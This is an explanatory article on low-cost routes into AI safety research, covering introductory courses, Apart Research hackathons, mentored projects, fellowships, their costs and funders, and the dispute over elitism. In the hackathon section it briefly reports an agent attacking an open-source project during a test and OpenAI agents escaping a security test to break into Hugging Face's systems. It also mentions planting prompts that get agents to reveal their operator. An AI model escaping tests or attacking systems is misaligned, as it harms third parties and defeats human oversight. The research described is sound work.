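# Open and low-cost ways into AI safety research: how they work, whom they reach, and the dispute over elitism

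## The stages of entry into AI safety research

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. In 2017 only a few dozen people worked on it full-time. Many people who join today come from software jobs, physics departments, law or government, and learn the subject in short programmes. Small non-profits run these programmes, mostly on philanthropic money, and they last from a weekend to most of a year.

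Field-building means bringing people into a research field and equipping them, instead of doing the research oneself. Funders also call it capacity-building. Much of it aims at low-barrier routes, which require little money, time, travel or prior credentials. For example, *Field Building Projects*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, lists "lowering barriers to entry" among the purposes of the center's workshops, competitions and courses. People disagree about whether the field as a whole is open enough. Some applicants and critics call it elitist, while others think strict selection is the best use of a small number of mentors.

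### What the researchers do, and how many there are

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, estimates that more than 80% of full-time technical safety researchers run experiments, mainly on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The rest do work closer to mathematics. The largest topic is interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a network. Other researchers train models to behave as intended, attack them to find weaknesses, or test them for dangerous abilities. Policy researchers study law and regulation, help write technical standards and advise governments.

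AI safety researchers work for four main kinds of employer. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research work only on safety. Universities have research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and several governments have set up institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

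Nobody has a good figure for how many people work in AI safety. Adding up estimated staff at just over a hundred organisations gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The comparable estimate for 2022 was 400. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from a career-advice non-profit, similarly puts the field at over a thousand people by 2025.

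The figure is probably too low. It leaves out people who do safety work at a university or company without using the label, and it relies on guesses about large employers, including a combined total of about 105 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated the safety staff at the leading companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the result as roughly 373 people at those three companies and xAI, about 200 of them at OpenAI. Replacing the 105 with 373 would raise the field's total to nearly 1,400, though some of the difference may come from half a year of hiring and a broader definition of safety staff. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 former students of one course provider, BlueDot Impact, now hold full-time AI safety roles.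 If the field had only 1,100 people, these former students would be almost all of it, which is hard to believe.

No reliable headcount exists for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), which reviewed published material on hiring in late April, lists such a count among the things someone should publish. Two other measures show growth. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the category's boundaries are imprecise. Zurek also estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish a research fellowship in 2026, about twice the number of jobs in the 2025 count.

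Of 954 safety conference papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only about 150 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation, training programme or funder. Even allowing for missed links, a large share of published safety research comes from people in ordinary university departments and company laboratories, many of whom presumably never went through a field-building programme.

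### The usual order

People who go through the programmes usually start with an introductory course, followed by a hackathon, a part-time mentored project, a full-time fellowship and then a job.

People usually start with a course from BlueDot Impact, which dates from 2021, to get an overview of the risks and the research. Its course on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) takes five days in its intensive form, and its technical course takes six. People who need programming skills can go on to ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which began in 2022 and runs an in-person bootcamp of four to five weeks in London. ARENA also puts its full curriculum online, and study groups work through it without a teacher.

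In a research hackathon, teams spend a few days producing a short research report on a set theme. Apart Research, founded in 2022, runs the best-known series and calls its events sprints. Many participants are attempting research of any kind for the first time, and the stronger teams can move on to longer projects with Apart.

In a mentored project, newcomers work part-time for weeks or months under an experienced researcher, usually online and without pay. AI Safety Camp, which held its first camp in 2018, is the oldest such programme. SPAR, which started in 2023 and now belongs to the non-profit Kairos, is the largest. The aim is a first solid result, preferably a paper at a major conference. The *Roadmap* warns that newcomers may not achieve this on the first try and will probably need several projects in a row.

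A fellowship is a selective research placement with a mentor, usually full-time, paid and about three months long. The most prominent is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began in 2021 as a part-time project of Stanford students. It now takes fellows in Berkeley and London for twelve weeks, with a possible extension of six to twelve months. Fellows are not employees, but they receive a stipend for living costs. Fellowships are much harder to get into than mentored projects. The *Roadmap* puts acceptance at about 5% for MATS, compared with about 20% for SPAR among people who apply to three to five projects.

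The next stage is a job, if one is available. The *Roadmap* estimates that the whole transition takes several months in the optimistic case and a year or more in the median case.

Few of these steps are compulsory, and many people skip some. A machine-learning researcher with several publications has little to gain from the early stages and can apply directly for jobs or the most selective fellowships. People with much less experience sometimes skip ahead too. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow who joined the OpenAI safety team's stream in autumn 2026 reports having had no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their résumé when they applied. The Astra Fellowship, a five-month placement in Berkeley, says it does not require prior AI safety experience. Others repeat the middle stages. The stages are best understood as ordered by increasing selectivity, since each mainly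 helps make an applicant credible at the next.

### What a barrier consists of

"Barrier to entry" lumps together at least five obstacles, and a programme can lower one while leaving the others where they were.

Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, surveyed programmes open to outsiders and found that most say plainly that they require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. But formal requirements are a poor guide to who gets in. The *Roadmap* reports, based on anecdote, that the median person admitted to a full-time paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading conference or something equivalent.

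The late stages pay participants, but the middle ones do not. Larkin lists a MATS stipend of $1,250 a week plus housing and meals, £15,000 for thirteen weeks at LASR Labs in London, and $8,400 a month at Astra. ARENA covers travel, accommodation and food. A SPAR or AI Safety Camp project pays nothing. Someone with a salary can fit one in after work, but a person with children or heavy debts may not have free evenings, and may also be afraid to give up a permanent job for a three-month stipend. One reader of *Stop applying and get to work*, a November 2025 post about people whose applications keep failing, wrote, "Not everyone can afford to leave paid work".

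Applying to programmes takes time, as does taking part in them. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on one unsuccessful application to MATS: four on the general form, thirteen on separate applications to mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Some of that work can be reused because other fellowships ask similar questions, but applicants still have to read about each new project. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications, which involved reading through mentor pages to learn about each project.

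Location is a small obstacle at the start, when nearly everything happens online, but a large one later. The main paid fellowships are in Berkeley, London and Cambridge. MATS sponsors US visas and several British programmes pay visa costs, but applicants can still be refused a visa. Policy jobs are tied even more closely to Washington or Brussels, and Zurek notes that some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. A reader replied to Zurek that when people in this field talk about "talent", they usually mean talent in the US, the UK and the EU, and that the few openings for everyone else are for technical people.

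Personal contacts are the hardest part of entry to measure. MATS asked yeedrag for two references, which are harder to get for a self-taught programmer than for a student in a well-known laboratory. Zurek thinks personal connections are now the most promising way to a first job for generalists, who run operations and programmes, because the fellowships select for research skill and rarely admit them. Fellows on site can also make more contacts, since they can talk to every mentor in the building, while participants in an online project mostly meet one mentor and a few teammates.

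The table gives a score for each part at each stage. The scores are rough judgements of a typical case, based on the programmes' published terms and applicants' accounts.

| Stage | Credentials | Money | Time | Place and visas | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | Low | Low (free) | Low (about a week) | Low (online) | Low |
| Hackathon | Low | Low (free) | Low (a weekend) | Low (mostly online) | Low |
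| Part-time mentored project | Medium | Medium (unpaid) | Medium (evenings for months) | Low (online) | Low to medium |
| Full-time fellowship | High | Low to medium (paid, but temporary) | High | High | Medium |
| Job | High | Low (salaried) | High (often a year or more of preparation) | High | Medium to high |

The low scores are mostly in the first two rows, where a participant gets an introduction and perhaps a short report. Paid places with close supervision score high in almost every column except money.

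### Who pays

Three funders come up repeatedly. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Zurek guesses that it supplies "likely way over 50%" of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It funds both organisations and individuals who want to change careers. In 2026 it gave one organisation, Kairos, $50 million for two years.

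The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller and pools donations, many from people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. It has been known mainly for modest grants to individuals, such as a few months' living costs for study or independent research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for organisations. A panel rates the applications, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, provides most of the money.

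Of the conference papers on safety from 2019 to 2026, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy and ten acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund, which is a crude indication of the two funders' relative weight. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Because so few people make these decisions, their view of what makes a newcomer promising has wide influence.

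### Two meanings of elitism

In this dispute, "elitism" can mean selecting for exceptional ability. 80,000 Hours gives the usual defence, which is that talent is "heavy-tailed", meaning that the best performers produce considerably more than their peers, so the field gains disproportionately from each highly skilled person who enters. Some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and the best candidate is often much better than the next. On this view, accepting only 5% of applicants is reasonable.

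"Elitism" can also mean favouring people who already have status, money or contacts. In a discussion below the *Roadmap*, the founder of Algoverse, a company that sells research mentoring and also runs a free safety fellowship, recalled that the scarce research places for students around Berkeley went disproportionately to those from expensive private schools. The founder has a commercial interest in making this complaint, but it is common, and the heavy-tailed argument does not justify favouring applicants with rich parents.

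A programme can be elitist in one sense and not the other. A fellowship that chose its fellows by an anonymous work test, paid them properly and arranged their visas would be extremely selective but fairly open to a poor applicant from Lagos. An unpaid placement that a professor gives to a friend's student is unselective but largely closed to such an applicant. Real programmes are harder to classify because selectors cannot observe ability directly. They rely on papers, references and past positions, and an applicant who could afford three unpaid projects will usually have more of these than an equally able one who could afford none.

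## Weekend research hackathons

Anyone can enter a research hackathon, and judges score a finished report instead of a CV, so publications and references matter less than they do in the later stages.

### One event from start to finish

Apart Research's next sprint will run online from Friday 11 to Sunday 13 December 2026. Its theme is how to tell whether a human is steering an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. People responding to a security incident need to know this because they can reach a human operator through legal or diplomatic channels but have to deal with an autonomous agent in other ways. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) describes a recent case in which an agent attacked an open-source project during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent had only loose supervision, but the project contributor who caught it assumed that a malicious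 person was closely directing it.

Teams choose among three tracks. In "Collect" they look for traces of real agents. In "Simulate" they build artificial cases where they already know who is in control. In "Attribute" they develop ways to tell who is in control. Apart suggests starting points but prescribes no method. A team could look at timing, for example, because an autonomous agent tends to act on a fixed schedule, while a human-directed one acts some time after a message reaches it. Or it could plant prompts that get an agent to reveal its model or its operator. Judges will favour methods that catch an agent before it does harm and that should still work on next year's agents.

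Signing up is free, and the form requires only a name, an email address and a location. Questions about job, publications and experience in AI safety are optional, and "No prior experience" is one of the answers offered. The format has changed little in four years. *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, an invitation from November 2022, asked for teams of one to six people and a PDF report, welcomed people who could not code, and offered prizes of up to $1,000.

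A plan Apart Research published for a San Francisco site in May 2025 shows how a weekend can run. On Friday participants heard an introduction, formed teams and started their research, so people could come without a team. On Saturday they worked on their projects and checked in with mentors, and on Sunday they presented their results. For the December event, each team must upload a PDF of its work by 11:59 p.m. on Sunday in the world's last time zone (6:59 a.m. on Monday in Bogotá). Code, slides and a recorded talk are optional.

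Judges then give each report three scores from one to five, for how much the work would matter if it succeeded, how soundly the team carried it out, and how clearly they wrote it up. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging a September 2026 sprint with Apart's public scoring guide. A three means "solid hackathon work", roughly what a competent team can do in a weekend. Apart expects at most about 5–10% of projects to earn a five on any one scale. Judges also write a critique, which Apart sends to the team without the judge's name.

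The December event has $8,000 in cash prizes, or about $34 a report if it draws as many reports as the September one, which is too little to serve as pay. Every participant also receives $500 in credits from a sponsor that sells AI training tools, and anyone who recruits a friend earns as much as the friend wins. Prize money varies between events. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), held in November, offered $4,000 worldwide, half of it for first place, and another $4,000 for people who attended in Los Angeles.

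For someone trying to enter the field, the opportunities that follow the hackathon probably matter more than the cash. Apart promises winners quicker access to its fellowship, introductions to mentors and help toward a publishable paper. Apart and its partner for the event, the AI security lab Abarian, will also invite the best teams to interviews or conversations about fellowships.

### After the weekend

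In November 2025, Apart Research described a three-step route. A team spent 48 hours on its hackathon report, four to six weeks in the "Studio" turning the idea into a research proposal, and four to six months in the fellowship turning the proposal into a conference paper. Apart added the Studio in late 2024. In its announcements for the last two sprints of 2026, it mentions only the fellowship as a follow-up.

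Apart Research could invite reliable and committed people to join another team even if it turned down their own proposal, according to its *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*.

Apart's fellowship is remote, and its budget of about $5,000 per fellow goes mainly to staff support, so it resembles a mentored project more than the full-time, paid placements at MATS. Apart also runs fellowships for partners. One of them, advertised in *Applications open for the secure program synthesis*, offers part-time work in small teams on mentor-led projects.

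Apart says its route has "a wide entry and a narrow exit" and is designed for some people to leave early. Those who leave after the weekend still have a report and some experience, while the staff concentrate on the people and projects they think most promising.

### From sign-up to paper

As of October 2026, Apart Research's *About* page lists more than 50 sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 reports, as well as more than 100 fellows and 60 publications.

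That is about five participants per report, but teams are smaller than that. At three Latin American sites in 2026, described below, an average of two to three and a half people worked on each report. If those sites are typical, perhaps half to two-thirds of the people Apart counts as participants submit a report. This estimate is rough, partly because some people take part more than once.

Far fewer people and projects reach the later steps. There is about one fellow for every 87 participants and one publication for every 28 reports. The second ratio probably overstates how often hackathon reports lead to publications, since Apart's own research staff also publish. In early 2026, Apart Research said it had 22 peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences.

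Apart's hackathons now appear to produce more reports per participant. In November 2025 Apart counted 45 hackathons, 5,000 participants and 485 reports, or about ten participants per report. Over the following eleven months it added about 3,700 participants and 1,200 reports, or about three participants per report. Apart may have changed what it counts, but the September 2026 sprint drew 234 reports from 971 sign-ups, about four sign-ups per report, which suggests that people do finish more often than they used to. AI coding agents are a likely reason.

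The number of fellows went from 105 to "100+". There may have been some growth that the rounded figure doesn't show, but the number of fellowship places has clearly not grown as fast as the number of reports.

### What a local site costs

Most Apart sprints are online, but local groups can set up hubs where participants work in the same room. In June 2026 Apart held a hackathon for Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with 17 hubs, including ones in São Paulo, Harare and Hanoi. Participants submitted 216 reports of four to eight pages each. Organisers of the Bogotá, Mérida and Guadalajara hubs kept accounts detailed enough to compare.

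A political scientist who had never attended a hackathon organised the Bogotá hub in six weeks, working evenings and weekends around a full-time job. The group rented a large house. There were 179 applicants, and 33 people came on the Friday. On Sunday, the day of a national election, 24 were still working, and 12 stayed until five the next morning to finish. Twenty-five people, most of whom had never done AI safety research, submitted 11 reports.

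The hub cost about $3,430, of which Apart paid about $3,030. The largest expense was food, at $1,594 for seven full meals and snacks. The house cost $528 and also gave people from other cities somewhere to sleep. Furniture, equipment, power and signs cost $411, AI tools for the organiser $329, travel support $306, advertising $177, and local transport and other small expenses $84. That is $104 per attendee, about $310 per finished report, and about $860 for each of the four projects that won a prize or an honourable mention.

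These figures cover only the extra cost of adding a site to an existing event. Apart paid for the prizes, judging and online platform. In 2025 it put the cost of a whole hackathon for 300 people at $12,500. Even twice that amount, spread over 216 reports, would add only about $116 to the cost of each. The figures also leave out the organiser's unpaid work, which matters more. A hundred hours at, say, $15 an hour would raise the cost of the Bogotá hub by nearly half.

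The $860 figure is the least reliable of the three. It depends on four awards, and with one fewer it would be about $1,140. Apart also divided the six winning places by region and set aside three for Latin America, so the Bogotá teams did not have to beat the whole field to win.

The hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara were cheaper. AI Safety México, a volunteer group, ran both at once and spent 38,728 pesos in total, or about $35 per person. Universities and local government provided the venues for free.

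| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Took part | 33 | 65, including 3 online |
| Reports | 11 | 19 |
| Total cost | about $3,430 | about $2,300 |
| Cost per participant | $104 | about $35 |
| Cost per report | about $310 | about $120 |
| Reports in the top 20% of all 216 | 6 | 1 |

Free venues explain only part of the cost difference. Without the house and the travel support, Bogotá would still have cost about $79 a head, and its food alone cost more per person than the whole Mexican event. But the Mexican event used a lot of donated time for 65 participants. It took three months to prepare and listed 6 organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, 6 mentors and 6 volunteers, though some of them may have filled two roles.

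Mérida had 44 people and Guadalajara had 18. Nine teams gave Mérida as their location and five gave Guadalajara. One report from Mérida reached the top 20%, and none from Guadalajara did. The numbers are too small to say that either city did better, and the accounts do not split the costs by city.

AI Safety México considers its results notable for such inexperienced teams, and one team won a place in the Apart Fellowship. But the judges ranked the reports below average overall. One of the 19 Mexican reports made the top 20% of the 216, compared with about four if they had been typical, and four made the top half, compared with nine or ten. Bogotá had six reports in the top 20%, compared with an expected two or so.

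This doesn't show that the money improved the reports, because the hubs also drew different participants. In Bogotá, more than five people applied for each one who attended, and two of the 13 people who answered a survey before the event had already published AI safety work, while nobody at the Mexican hubs had. Many of the participants in Mexico were students who expected to build a product. The organisers noticed this only because they held a three-hour practice session on the first day, which gave mentors time to steer the teams toward research questions.

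The Bogotá organiser concluded that talent and money were both easier to find than organisers' time. The organiser had a stake in this conclusion, since they were asking funders for a salary to do the work full-time, but the fact that one volunteer received 179 applications lends it some support.

### The case for weekends

The main argument for hackathons is that judges look at work before credentials. At the Bogotá hub, for example, most people who submitted would have had no AI safety research to put on a fellowship application. Open entry also helps people with established careers in other fields. Apart roughly estimates that 30–40% of its 2025 participants were mid-career technical workers. They may be strong engineers or physicists but have no relevant work to show a safety organisation. Apart credited its programmes with 30 job placements by late 2025.

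Hackathons also let people find out whether they like the work without moving or leaving a job. A participant might spend about as long on a sprint as yeedrag spent on the unsuccessful MATS application, but comes away with a finished report, a judge's critique and some idea of what research is like. At $12,500 for 300 people, a sprint costs the organiser about $42 per participant, and Apart says it can take two or three times as many people for little more money.

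Location also matters less. Apart counts more than 120 nationalities among its participants. In the June event, reports in the top 10% came from six of the 17 hubs, including Harare and Da Nang, far from the paid fellowships in Berkeley and London. But most hubs had no report in the top 10%, including New Delhi, which submitted 21. Open entry gives people in these cities a chance to be noticed, but it can't make up for a lack of mentors and earlier training.

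Hackathons can also respond quickly to events. In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-September Apart and the French centre CeSIA had organised a sprint on responding to such incidents, and in November Apart held another on groups of agents. A fellowship that chooses its mentors and projects months in advance could not easily respond as quickly.

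### Shallow reports and tired judges

Two days is a short time for research, and many reports are weak. Of the eight that Schipper judged from the September sprint, two "stood up properly". The average score for soundness was about 2.4 out of five, below the level that Apart describes as solid hackathon work, and no report received a five on any scale. This is a small sample from one judge, and low scores are not surprising because the event required no background in the subject. But a hackathon report is usually an early test of an idea, so readers should be careful about relying on its findings.

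Judging takes a lot of time. Apart told its judges to expect 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback. For 234 reports, that is 78 to 117 hours, even if only one judge reads each. If every judge takes eight reports, the organisers need about 30 judges. Many of the people best qualified to judge are senior researchers whom fellowships also want as mentors.

Judges also get tired. Schipper read seven reports in one evening and the eighth the next day, then used a short script to compare scores for the first four with those for the last four. The average presentation score had risen from 2.50 to 3.25, which may partly be because the later reports were better written. To check, Schipper reread the first four and decided that the original scoring had been too harsh on two of them.

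A small error of this kind matters little for most participants, but it could decide whether Apart offers further help to a team near the cut-off. Few judges check themselves as carefully as Schipper did. A second reader for reports near the cut-off would help, but would take still more judging time.

### Whether anyone continues on Monday

Critics of hackathons often say that teams abandon their projects as soon as the event is over. No published study has tracked what happens to projects after AI safety sprints, but researchers have studied software hackathons in some detail.

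The most useful study is *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020). It covers 592 projects from 73 in-person hackathons, most of them at universities, held in April and May 2018. Each project had a public code repository on the website GitHub, which records every saved change, or "commit". The researchers collected these records about six months later and checked how long people had kept working.

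Although 53.6% of the teams had written that they planned to continue, only 35.3% of the projects had at least one commit after the event. That figure fell to 17% by the sixth day and to 3.55% after five months.

Nolte and colleagues also looked for features associated with continuing a project. In the first six days, teams that had prepared code before the event had about twice the odds of continuing, and each additional technology in a project was associated with 29% higher odds. Winning a prize was also strongly associated with continuing, especially when there were few prizes. They estimated that a team that won the only prize among ten teams had about five times the odds of a team that won nothing. A stated plan to continue made no clear difference in that first week.

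Over the following months, projects lasted longer when team members had different skills, when those skills suited the technologies they were using, and when the team wanted to find users or funding. Projects with very intense work in the first week were less likely to last.

None of this proves cause and effect. Good projects are more likely both to win prizes and to continue, even if the prize makes no difference. The statistical model was also poor at identifying which projects would continue. In a test on 99 projects, it found only five of the 25 that continued in the short term. Its overall accuracy was 76%, but guessing that every project would stop would have been 75% accurate.

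McIntosh and Hardin found much the same pattern in a larger study of 11,889 projects from American student hackathons in 2018–19. About 77% of all commits came in the first week, and only 7% of projects had any activity six months after the event. Wilson (2021), who reviews the study in *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?*, points out that it did not examine the effect on participants, many of whom come to meet people and learn how to work on code together.

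Other people sometimes reuse a team's work after a hackathon. Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off Events?*, traced exact copies of code from 22,183 hackathon projects. About a third of the code written during the events turned up in other projects, mostly small ones. The people who wrote it had usually done little to encourage this, and few intended to continue the project themselves. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes a study of five teams. About 70% of the members said they meant to continue, but none of them did. Other groups already working on something similar took up two of the projects.

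These results apply only loosely to AI safety. A team can turn a research report into a paper without touching the original code, or start again in a new repository, and a count of commits would miss both. Also, Apart mainly hopes to find people, so a participant who drops a weekend project but takes a course the following month would still count as a success.

Still, the studies give good reason to doubt that a team will continue just because it says it will. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, advises organisers to think about continuation before the event and to find and support those who want to go on, because interest can fade quickly. Apart tries to do this through its follow-on programmes, but they reach few teams. If fellows worked in groups of three, 100 fellows would represent about 33 projects, or 2% of the 1,700 reports. Some other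 teams will have continued without Apart's help, but there is no count of them.

### What a report shows when an AI agent wrote the code

AI coding agents have changed how much a team can finish in a weekend. These programs take instructions in ordinary language, then write, run and correct code with little help. Hackathon projects can now be nearly ready for real use by the final presentation, according to *4 tips for your next hackathon* (Anderson, 2026), a newsletter from a company that sells tools to programmers. The company has an interest in saying so, but the rise in finished reports at Apart's events is consistent with the claim.

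In *Code for All*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a month-long online hackathon they organised, which drew 229 sign-ups from people ranging from complete beginners to experienced engineers. Participants had to produce all their code with language models and could not edit any of it by hand. The organisers suggested two hours for a simple web page with working buttons and forms, 24 hours for an application with a database, and 72 hours, about the length of an Apart sprint, for a finished application running online.

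This helps newcomers because a lawyer or biologist with a good question about AI systems no longer needs a programmer on the team to run a basic experiment. Teams can also spend more of the weekend on their question and less on fixing broken code.

AI agents have made a hackathon report weaker evidence of a team's skills. Working code used to be fairly good evidence that someone on the team could program, and clear writing was evidence that someone could explain the work. An agent can now produce both, along with a sensible-looking paragraph on the study's limitations. This weakens the best argument for hackathons, which is that they are supposed to judge people by their work. Teams that can afford better AI tools may also have an advantage, although sponsors' free credits reduce it.

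Some would say hackathons are still a fair test, because safety researchers use coding agents in their jobs too. Choosing a question, directing an agent and noticing when its results are wrong are all useful research skills. But a finished report doesn't show whether the team noticed wrong results, because a team that accepted whatever its agent produced can hand in much the same report as one that checked everything.

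Organisers can ask for more evidence of what participants contributed. Chen and colleagues required complete chat histories and scored the quality of the prompts. Apart does not require such records for its December event. They would help judges, but would also give them many more pages to read in the half hour they have for each report.

Schipper asked quicker questions of every report: whether a stranger could use the result, whether an outsider could check the main claim, whether the team had read the original sources, and whether it had stated what the work does not show. Schipper counted the answers only toward soundness, which was scored separately from presentation, so that a polished report would not get credit for good methods. This is a sensible precaution when an agent can produce a polished report in minutes, although the questions test the report more than its authors.

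Talking to a team is probably the best way to check whether its members left all the thinking to an AI agent. A mentor in Guadalajara told AI Safety México that by the final presentations participants could point to where their solution broke and what it assumed. People who had relied entirely on an agent would have struggled to do that. Questioning each of 234 teams for ten minutes would take 39 hours, so it makes more sense to question only the teams Apart is considering inviting to continue.

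## Free courses and part-time mentored projects

Free courses and mentored projects last longer than hackathons, so someone with experience can answer questions and correct mistakes while participants work. Hackathon teams get much of their expert feedback afterward, in a judge's critique.

### How an online course works

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, spread over either six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing on their own, then join a two-hour video call with about eight peers. A facilitator who knows the field leads the call, answers technical questions and challenges people's assumptions. The topics include interpretability, tests for dangerous behaviour, and AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it.

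BlueDot asks applicants when they are free and looks for a group that suits their schedule. Applicants should know roughly how developers train a language model, and BlueDot offers a two-hour introduction for those who don't. It recommends taking its AGI strategy course first but does not require it. It wants researchers, engineers and promising people early in their careers, but invites anyone who doesn't quite fit these groups to apply. BlueDot does not give an acceptance rate on the course page.

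BlueDot also selects people during the course. Its staff look for "high-potential participants" and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships, so participants who do the same reading can leave with quite different prospects.

BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, up from the 5,000 reported in an earlier BlueDot Impact overview. The format can grow this quickly partly because it uses little expert time. Six two-hour calls with a group of eight take 1.5 hours of facilitator time per participant, not counting preparation.

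The format goes back to a course that EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran online in the summer of 2021. Before that, people in Cambridge curious about AI safety could only join a discussion group that read one paper at a time. Newcomers felt lost and stopped coming, while experienced members learned little. For the course, the researcher Richard Ngo put together a reading list in a sensible order. EA Cambridge accepted 168 of about 260 applicants, as many suitable people as its 28 facilitators could handle, and ranked them by what they already knew so that the members of each small group had similar backgrounds.

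About 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Many said the weekly meeting was valuable because it made them do the reading. Most skipped the written exercises or got little from them, since facilitators didn't ask about them. Only 83 people returned the feedback form, and they were probably more enthusiastic than the rest. Still, their comments suggest that a course helps largely by giving people a deadline and company, since the readings were free online.

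The course ended with an optional project of about ten hours over four weeks. Many participants wanted more time or more help from experts, and many would have liked a partner.

BlueDot Impact now runs the project as a separate programme, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Participants spend 25 hours extending a published paper or improving research code, and meet an expert and about eight peers for an hour each week. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inside of language models. Everyone publishes a write-up. Graduates of the technical course get priority. Participants should be comfortable with code, but those who aren't can do a written project instead.

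Anyone may also use BlueDot's curricula to teach their own group (Landes, *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses*, 2026). AI Safety Collab helps local groups run an eight-week course with an optional four-week project, and reports that 63% of participants completed its earlier rounds. These groups need less of BlueDot's staff time, but somebody local has to organise them and lead the discussions.

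### How newcomers find a project

AI Safety Camp and SPAR offer longer projects. Someone with more experience proposes each project, reads the applications and chooses the team, so newcomers don't need their own idea. According to a commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, people usually apply to paid fellowships first, take one of these less competitive, unpaid places if they are rejected, and then apply for the paid fellowships again.

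The two programmes differ mainly in how senior the leader is and how much work the leader does. The table uses their terms for early 2026, taken from AI Safety Camp's call for project leads, the home page for its *11th edition*, and SPAR's pages for mentors (*Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*) and newcomers (*Connecting rising talent with expertise to tackle risks from AI*).

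| | AI Safety Camp | SPAR |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 27 | 137 |
| Typical leader | At least one year into a PhD, or has completed a safety research programme or internship | Late PhD student, former MATS fellow or more senior |
| Leader's weekly hours | At least 10 | 2–10 |
| Newcomer's weekly hours | 10 | 5–20 |
| Length | 14 weeks | Three months |
| Newcomer's total hours | About 140 | About 65–260 |
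| Final event | Online presentations | Online Demo Day with prizes |

At AI Safety Camp, project leaders work on the project alongside their team. They don't need an original idea or a finished plan to apply. Everyone who applies to lead by the deadline gets at least one call with an organiser, who also comments on their written plan. The camp then judges the improved version. Once the camp has posted the accepted projects, newcomers have about three weeks to apply, either to particular projects or to all of them through one general form.

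Many of the camp's projects require no programming. In the 2026 edition, one team planned a YouTube channel about the risk of losing control of AI, and another set out to model how countries might reach a treaty to pause AI development. A project on the psychological risks of chatbots welcomed entry-level researchers. More technical teams studied how AI agents collude in simulated markets or tried to provoke rare, dangerous behaviour in AI agents. In a fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp says its newcomers include people from law and hardware design, and from countries such as India.

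SPAR works more like a small university research group. Mentors offer projects from their existing research agendas, write the application questions and choose how many people to take, if any. SPAR advertises the projects, handles the administration, requires regular written reports and can give each project up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing. Newcomers don't need research experience, and many have none, but mentors often want a specific skill, such as economics or a particular programming language. Most projects lead to a paper or preprint with the newcomers as co-authors.

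AI Safety Camp does not give an acceptance rate with its list of projects, but SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives rates by the number of projects people applied to. In the autumn 2025 round, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

SPAR uses these numbers to encourage people to apply widely, which is good advice, but each extra application helps less than it seems to. The figures imply roughly a 9% chance per application for people who sent one or two, and about 5% for people who sent more. If the chance had stayed at 9%, eight applications would have given someone better than even odds. People who apply to many projects probably include some that don't suit them. Picking a less popular project may help as much as applying to more of them, since one project received 249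 applications and another five.

These rates are probably out of date. Kairos, which runs SPAR, had 309 newcomers on 80 projects in the autumn of 2025. Kairos (2026) later reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept "well over 500" people. If each application came from a different person and SPAR accepted 550, about 9% got in, which is lower than even the 2025 rate for people who tried one or two projects. Kairos says many of the additional applications are weaker, so the odds for a well-prepared applicant have probably fallen less.

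### What a mentor does for a beginner

Newcomers get much more expert time on a mentored project than on a course. SPAR's autumn 2025 round had nearly four people per project. At that ratio, a mentor who works two to ten hours a week provides about 7 to 34 hours per newcomer over three months.

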